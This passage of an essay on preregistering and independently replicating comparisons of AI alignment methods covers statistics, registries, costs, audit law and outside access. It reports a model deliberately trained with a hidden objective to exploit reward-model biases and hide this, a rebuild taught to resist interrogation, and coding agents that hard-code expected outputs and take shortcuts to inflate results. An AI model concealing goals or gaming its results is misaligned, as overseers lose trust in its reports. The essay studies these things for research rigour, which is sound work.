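The claim should be no broader than the experiment. This experiment covers a single model, so a win would not show that the method reduces deception in language models generally. The developer should also list secondary measures, such as how often each model refuses harmless requests, so that it can't leave a drawback out of the final paper.

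The number of seeds follows from the smallest difference that matters. Suppose early experiments suggest a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. With ten runs per method, the standard error of the difference is

$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{10}} \approx 0.89$$

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.9 points on each side of the measured difference. The developer can therefore say in advance what each result would mean.

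| Reduction in deception compared with DPO (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| More than 1.9 | The new method is better |
| Between 1.1 and 1.9 | Inconclusive |
| Between −1.1 and 1.1 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| Between −1.9 and −1.1 | Inconclusive |
| Less than −1.9 | The new method is worse |

In the middle row, the whole confidence interval lies within 3 points of zero. The boundaries will move a little once the developer knows the actual variation between runs, but the rule that sets them stays the same.

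If the new method reduces deception by 3 points, this experiment has about an 89% chance of finding that it is better. If the methods are equally good, the chance of a false win is 2.5%. By Bayes' rule, a reader who was 50% confident beforehand that the new method was better should be about 97% confident after a win, compared with 61% if developers report a win in 60% of cases where the methods are equally good.

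That calculation allows only for chance. If the outside team chose a bad setting for DPO, the new method would probably win no matter how carefully everyone followed the plan.

The stopping rule matters because a developer who tests for significance repeatedly is more likely to find it by luck. With five evenly spaced checks at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of a false positive in either direction rises to about 14%. A developer who wants to stop early can use a stricter threshold at each check, but has to register that threshold too.

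The whole plan requires 60 training runs, a quarter of the number in Li's study. A company could not carry out this plan with its largest model. It could still register the claim, the measures and the analysis for a single run, and say in advance that the result will not show how much the method's results vary between runs.

### When a developer runs first and registers later

Training runs are much easier to hide than drug trials. A developer could train two small models overnight, see that the new method did better, and register the comparison in the morning.

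Compute logs make it harder for a developer to hide training runs. A computing cluster normally records when each job started, how long it ran and how many chips it used. The developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of these records with the registry every week and let an auditor inspect the originals later. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's bills are a separate record.

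The final runs can also include proof of when they were done. The developer could commit to taking its seeds from a random number that a public service will publish after the registration, and an outside team could write the test questions after both methods' settings are final. Neither safeguard rules out earlier, secret runs on other machines, but luck in those runs would not carry over to new seeds and new questions.

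Developers could still choose test conditions that favor their method. A developer might privately try five models, find that its method beats DPO on only one, and register a comparison on that model. The registered win would be real, but it would be little evidence of how the method performs on the other four. Only complete logs or a test on a model chosen by someone else would reveal how limited the win was.

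A developer could also register several comparisons and publish the one that worked. If each of five comparisons between equally good methods has a 2.5% chance of a false win, the chance of at least one is about 12%. A public registry helps because the four unfinished entries remain visible, which they would not in a private repository like Vaid's.

### When the work is exploratory

Hullman objects to rewarding preregistration because much of machine learning advances through trial and error. Google DeepMind's team needed many weeks to find a midtraining recipe that worked, so nobody could have written down the final recipe at the start of the project.

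A separate confirmatory stage deals with most of this. Developers can explore as they like, then freeze the method, register the claim and test it with new seeds and questions. They have to report how much exploration they did, but they don't have to register it.

Vaid's experiments show that the two can alternate quickly. In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% did in the first round of the second, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid registered a third experiment to find out why and traced the difference to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After 22% of the cheating detector's flags in the first experiment proved wrong, Vaid also improved the detector. Registration did not prevent any of this, because each protocol covered only the next experiment.

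The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires registration for trials, in which researchers assign people to a treatment, but only encourages it for observational studies. A conference could similarly require registration from authors who claim that their method beats another, but not from those who only introduce or explore an idea.

The extra stage still takes time and compute, and some developers will skip it if they can publish without it. Hullman's concern that such rules favour easily specified questions also remains.

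### When the form is only a form

A developer can fill in every field of a registration form and still run a poor comparison. A registry clerk could catch a vague entry such as "We will use standard hyperparameters for the baseline", but would probably miss the problem with "We will use $\beta = 0.1$ for SimPO", which is precise but sets $\beta$ far too low.

Reviewing the plan for an experiment before there are results is the best remedy, because an expert can object while the plan can still change. If Model Spec Midtraining had registered deliberative alignment without its reinforcement learning stage as a baseline, a reviewer could have asked for that stage to be added or for a narrower claim. Once the experiment is over, addressing the same criticism requires new training runs, and authors have a strong reason to resist it.

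Someone also has to compare the finished paper with the registration. Peer reviewers seldom do. In the analysis Hullman cites, only 5% mentioned opening the preregistration. Goldacre and colleagues needed one to seven hours per trial, which is a lot to ask of an unpaid reviewer. Hullman accepts that AI systems could do much of this work.

Reviewers can miss a weak baseline in a plan as easily as in a paper, especially if few people know the rival method well. Reviewers may also be friends or competitors of the developer. A rigorous plan can still use the wrong measure, such as a staged scenario that the model recognises as a test.

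Enforcement is likely to be harder than in medicine. Medical journals could insist on registration because researchers needed to publish in them, and the FDA can pursue companies that don't post their results. AI conferences have some of the same power over academics. But companies announce many of their alignment results on their own websites, where no outside editor can reject them. Unless customers or regulators start asking for registration, companies will mostly register comparisons in which a bad result wouldn't matter much to them.

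## What replication by an outside party would require

Registration can't reveal whether a developer tuned the baseline badly or whether its code has a bug. Someone else has to repeat the work to find out, and "replication" can mean three different things.

### Rescoring, retraining and rebuilding

Rescoring means that outsiders use new questions, another judge or a more careful version of the same test to evaluate models the developer has already trained. Retraining means that they run the developer's code on the developer's data and test the resulting models. Rebuilding means that they implement the method themselves from its published description, often for a different starting model.

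| Developer's choice | Can rescoring check it? | Can retraining check it? | Can rebuilding check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No | Only if the code accepts other models | Yes |
| Training data | No | Only by changing the data | Yes |
| Baseline | Only if the developer released that model too | Yes | Yes |
| Tuning budget | No | Only with a new search | Only with a new search |
| Measure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
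| Number of seeds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs reported | No | No | No |
| Wording | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Rescoring is quick, but a model from a lucky training run will keep doing well however often people test it. Retraining with new seeds removes that luck but repeats any mistake in the code. For example, Li's runs were identical because a software fault kept the seed from properly reaching the PyTorch component that shuffles the training data. An outsider who reran the original code with five new seeds could have got the same model five times and concluded that the method was perfectly stable. Li thinks the same fault probably affects other studies that spread training over several chips.

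Rebuilding avoids inherited faults, but a failed rebuild is harder to interpret because the outsiders may have made their own mistake. It therefore makes sense to start with rescoring, then move to retraining and finally rebuilding. If retraining succeeds and rebuilding fails, the effect probably depends on something in the code or data that is missing from the description.

Replicators also have to decide what would count as success. Suppose the developer reported a lead of $D_1$ with standard error $s_1$, and the replicators measure a lead of $D_2$ with standard error $s_2$. If both experiments measure the same true difference, then 95% of the time

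$$|D_2 - D_1| \le 1.96\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$$

A developer might train once with each method and report a 6-point lead. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, $s_1$ is about 2.8. For replicators who train ten times with each method, $s_2$ is about 0.9. By this formula, any lead between 0.2 and 11.8 points is consistent with the original, so the replication can hardly contradict it. The replication is the better estimate, so if it finds a lead of one point, the method probably adds about one point.

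Because small experiments exaggerate the gains they detect, replicators should also plan for a smaller gap than the developer reported.

### What a replicator has to be given

| Needed | Rescoring | Retraining | Rebuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | No | Yes | Any suitable open model |
| Trained models, for both methods | Yes | Useful as a check | Useful as a check |
| Training data | No | Yes | The data, or the recipe for making it |
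| Code | For scoring only | Yes | No |
| Scoring prompts and the judge's version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Settings the developer tried | No | Yes | Yes |
| Compute | Little | The original amount for each new run | The same, plus tuning |
| Legal permission | To test the models | To train on the weights and data | To train on the open model |
| Right to publish | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Developers who share their work often leave out the baseline model. A company may release its new model but not the version trained with the older method, so outsiders can't rescore the comparison. Saving and releasing a second set of weights takes almost no effort if the company is already releasing the first.

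Legal permission can be difficult to get when a commercial model generated the training data, because the model's provider may restrict what people can train on its output. The right to publish matters most when the developer grants special access, because the developer can then attach conditions.

### What it costs

Li priced an H100 at $3 an hour in March 2026. Rental prices change, so the figures below are rough, but doubling them would not change the overall conclusion.

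| Work | H100 GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Li's whole comparison, about 240 runs | 235 | $700 |
| The DPO tuning study by Mahadik and colleagues | 11,849 | $36,000 |
| One of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* | 20,000 | $60,000 |
| An illustrative frontier model | 700 million | $2 billion |

The last row assumes that training a frontier model takes $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations, which is roughly where the long-run trend in training compute points. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that:

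$$\frac{10^{27}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3600} \approx 7 \times 10^{8} \text{ GPU-hours}$$

A company that owns newer chips would pay less, but the model would still cost about three million times as much as Li's study.

Few replicators would need to repeat the whole training process. Most alignment methods are applied after pretraining, so a replicator with access to the company's pretrained model would repeat only the last stage. Companies also run many of their comparisons on smaller models, as OpenAI did with midtraining and Anthropic with its advice data. Repeating such an experiment once would take about as much compute as the company used. The main obstacle to replicating these studies is getting access to the weights.

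For small open models, staff time costs more than compute. Paying a researcher for a month to rebuild a method costs far more than $700. Sharing results can save both staff time and compute. Mahadik and colleagues released the scores of their intermediate and final models, so others can study DPO tuning without training new models.

### A developer that makes its own work testable

In early 2025 Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams try to discover it. The model exploited biases in reward models, for example by adding unwanted film recommendations, and concealed this. Outsiders couldn't study the model because it was built on private weights.

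In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the auditing game model organism on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights anyone can download, and released the new model with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They reused the original synthetic documents describing the biases. The original recipe then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but they used DPO instead because reinforcement learning needs complicated infrastructure. Another round of DPO taught the model to resist questioning.

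Most of the original behaviour reappeared. The rebuilt model exploited five biases that the DPO training had left out, and after the final round it almost never confessed to an automated interrogator. However, two tricks that had sometimes made the original model reveal its secret essentially failed on the rebuilt one. In the original study, having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a third-person description of an AI assistant worked in 11.4%.

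Sheshadri and colleagues tried each trick 100 times. If the first still worked 1.2% of the time, 100 attempts would produce no confession about 30% of the time, so its failure is weak evidence that it stopped working. For the second trick, the corresponding chance is less than one in 100,000, so that difference is real. But its cause is unknown, because the starting model, the training method and the format of the documents had all changed.

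The original laboratory did this rebuild with some of the same people, so it is weak evidence that the method works when others use it. It is much more useful as a precedent, because Anthropic made a private experiment testable without releasing Claude and published a result that went against its earlier paper. But the model was deliberately misaligned for practising audits, and a company might be less willing to do the same for a training method it uses in its products.

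### Looking at the records inside a company

Some outsiders can now see internal data that no replication would uncover. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. The data included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area, and benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to a METR description quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

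METR was not comparing training methods, but someone with that kind of access could find out how many runs the developer left out, which none of the three kinds of replication can show. METR also published results that a developer might have skipped. Its main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and it reported that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

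Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing material in general terms. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the main points, much as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

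A comparison of two alignment methods should need fewer redactions. Readers need the two scores, the variation between runs and the number of settings tried for each method, and a competitor could not learn how to build a better model from these. A company could withhold the training details and still let an outside team publish the size of the gain.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected model checkpoints (copies saved during training), relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and compute for its own tests. One of the claims it will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not merely because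 a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The published terms cover examining models and records from training that OpenAI has already done. They don't mention training the same model again with a rival method, which is a bigger gap for testing a training method.

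### Whether audit law reaches these comparisons

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that developers will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Many of the law's main requirements apply only to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

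According to FMG Law, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists what a framework must cover, including how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity, internal governance and use of third-party evaluations. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

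Nothing in these descriptions suggests that an auditor would check whether one training method works better than another. If a company's framework named a training method as a safeguard, the auditor could check whether the company had used it as promised. That check wouldn't establish whether the method works better than the one it replaced. A company could make replication part of the audit by promising it in the framework, but the law seems to leave that choice to the company.

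Finding auditors may also be difficult. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argues that the law calls for a profession that does not yet exist.

### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could do much of the work of replication. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 tasks built from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its use in science. In each task, an agent receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has 60 minutes and a seventh of an H200 chip to reproduce the figure by running the experiment. If the full experiment won't fit within those limits, the agent has to design a faithful smaller version.

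They then trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that directs a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the tasks from machine learning papers, the kind it had trained on, and on 60% of tasks from a separate set of science papers. On the science tasks, its average lead was 6% over Claude and 8% over Codex.

This is also a developer's comparison, and it has the usual weaknesses. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday to score well with an LLM judge based on GPT-5.5, and used the same kind of judge to compare it with rivals that had not been trained this way. They tried to improve Codex's prompt, but this narrowed the gap only slightly. Human experts also preferred Faraday's work, but on attempts where Faraday already had the advantage in the judge's scores.

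The faults reported in other agents matter more to anyone who wants to use agents as replicators, because they can lead an agent to confirm a false result. The frontier agents were more likely than Faraday to write the expected output directly into the code instead of producing it by experiment. They also shrank experiments in ways that left the paper's claim untested, and took shortcuts that made their own results look better.

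Replica's scoring doesn't fully protect against that, since one of its five criteria is how closely the new figure resembles the original. This is reasonable for training, because famous papers are mostly right. But it rewards an agent for agreeing with the paper, and a replicator has to be equally willing to disagree. A better test would include papers with results known to be wrong and score agents on whether they noticed.

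The compute limit is also a problem. A seventh of a chip for an hour is 0.14 GPU-hours, less than half of what one of Li's DPO runs needed on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Agents under that limit would have to test alignment methods on even smaller models, and Li's rankings did not carry over from small models to larger ones. Agents could avoid this with more compute, but then using them would save only labour.

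Someone still has to check the agents' work. Falck and colleagues paid experts £150 to rank three or six attempts at a task, or £25 to £50 per attempt, while the chip time for one attempt would cost well under a dollar at Li's price. Agents therefore seem most useful for retraining, where the code and data exist and a person can rerun them to verify the result. When an agent rebuilds from a description, it has more room to fill gaps with whatever gives the expected answer. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

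### Who pays, and who chooses the claim

If a developer pays for the replication, the replicator has a reason to please it. METR avoids this more carefully than most. It is funded mainly by donations, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for a similar separation, saying that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

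Access also makes the outside party dependent on the developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that METR's need for good working relationships with the companies influenced some of its decisions, such as setting a fairly high bar for which redactions to contest. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, but a test of two companies' methods would produce such a comparison.

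Job offers can also tie outside assessors to a developer. During the Anthropic project, one member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The four assessors in OpenAI's programme vary in how closely they are tied to the company. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying one of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, for more than $5 billion.

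None of this has stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks were low but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. Still, it would be safer for several developers, governments and charities to pay into a fund that assigns the replicators than to rely on a series of private arrangements.

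The choice of which claim to test matters as much as the funding. A developer would offer its strongest result, while a sceptic would pick the one most likely to fail. Choosing claims at random from everything a company has published in a year would avoid both problems. The share that failed to replicate would also give the first real estimate of how often the wins developers report are false.

Rivals are useful replicators if readers allow for their interests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a neutral team confirms a real improvement 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. A rival that hopes the method fails might confirm a real improvement only 60% of the time and a false one 2%. A reader who starts out 50% confident that the method is better would be about 97% confident after a rival confirms the improvement, and 94% after a neutral team does. If the replication fails, the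 reader's confidence would fall to about 29% if a rival ran it and 17% if a neutral team did.

| Who replicates | Confidence after a success | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral team | 94% | 17% |
| Rival that hopes for failure | 97% | 29% |

If a rival developer replicates the result, that is slightly more convincing than a replication by a neutral team, because the rival has a reason to want the method to fail. For the same reason, a rival's failure to replicate it is less convincing than a neutral team's. A rival has less reason to want the method to fail if it could adopt the method itself, as Google DeepMind could with midtraining.

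The original developers should review the protocol before anyone trains a model. They would have spotted that Li's $\beta$ for SimPO was far too small. Their review also makes it harder for them to blame a later failure on a setting they had approved. Their comments should be public and have a deadline, and the replicators should be free to reject them. Once the results are in, the developers should be able to correct facts and publish a reply, but the replicators should write the conclusions. Anthropic had more control when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, because it could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text.

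### A scheme for methods that cost too much to retrain

If a company reports that a new method reduces deception in its largest model, and nobody can afford to train that model again, an outside team could still register a plan and then test the claim in parts.

1. The company rebuilds its method on an open model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, and releases the code and data. The outside team retrains it and the baseline at two or more sizes, with at least five seeds for each method and a fresh search for the baseline's settings.
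2. On the smallest internal model for which the company claims the effect, its staff repeat the alignment stage with both methods. The outside team chooses the seeds and watches the logs. The weights never leave the company.
3. The company keeps the full-size model and a full-size baseline, and the outside team scores both on questions the company has not seen. If the company never trained a full-size baseline, it has to drop the claim that the method beats one at that size.
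4. An auditor with access to the compute records counts the runs and settings for each method, including abandoned ones, and publishes the counts.
5. The contract gives the outside team the right to publish the scores, the variation between runs and a list of anything the company redacted.

Short runs could make the internal test cheaper, as they can for tuning. But two methods may improve at different speeds, so at least one pair of runs should go to completion.

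Results from each part of the scheme help interpret the others. If the method wins on the open models and the internal one, and the gain doesn't shrink as the models grow, a win on the full-size pair is unlikely to be luck. If it wins only on the full-size pair, the gain might appear only at that scale, or the company might have had a lucky run, and the scheme can't distinguish between these explanations. If it wins only on the company's own questions, the choice of questions is the most likely explanation.

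The compute for the open models would cost a modest amount. If one run took 200 GPU-hours, an invented but generous figure for a model of several billion parameters, 20 final runs and 40 tuning runs would take 12,000 GPU-hours and cost $36,000 at Li's price. Staff would probably cost more. METR's project at Anthropic took about half a person-year, and a replication that included internal runs could easily take as long.
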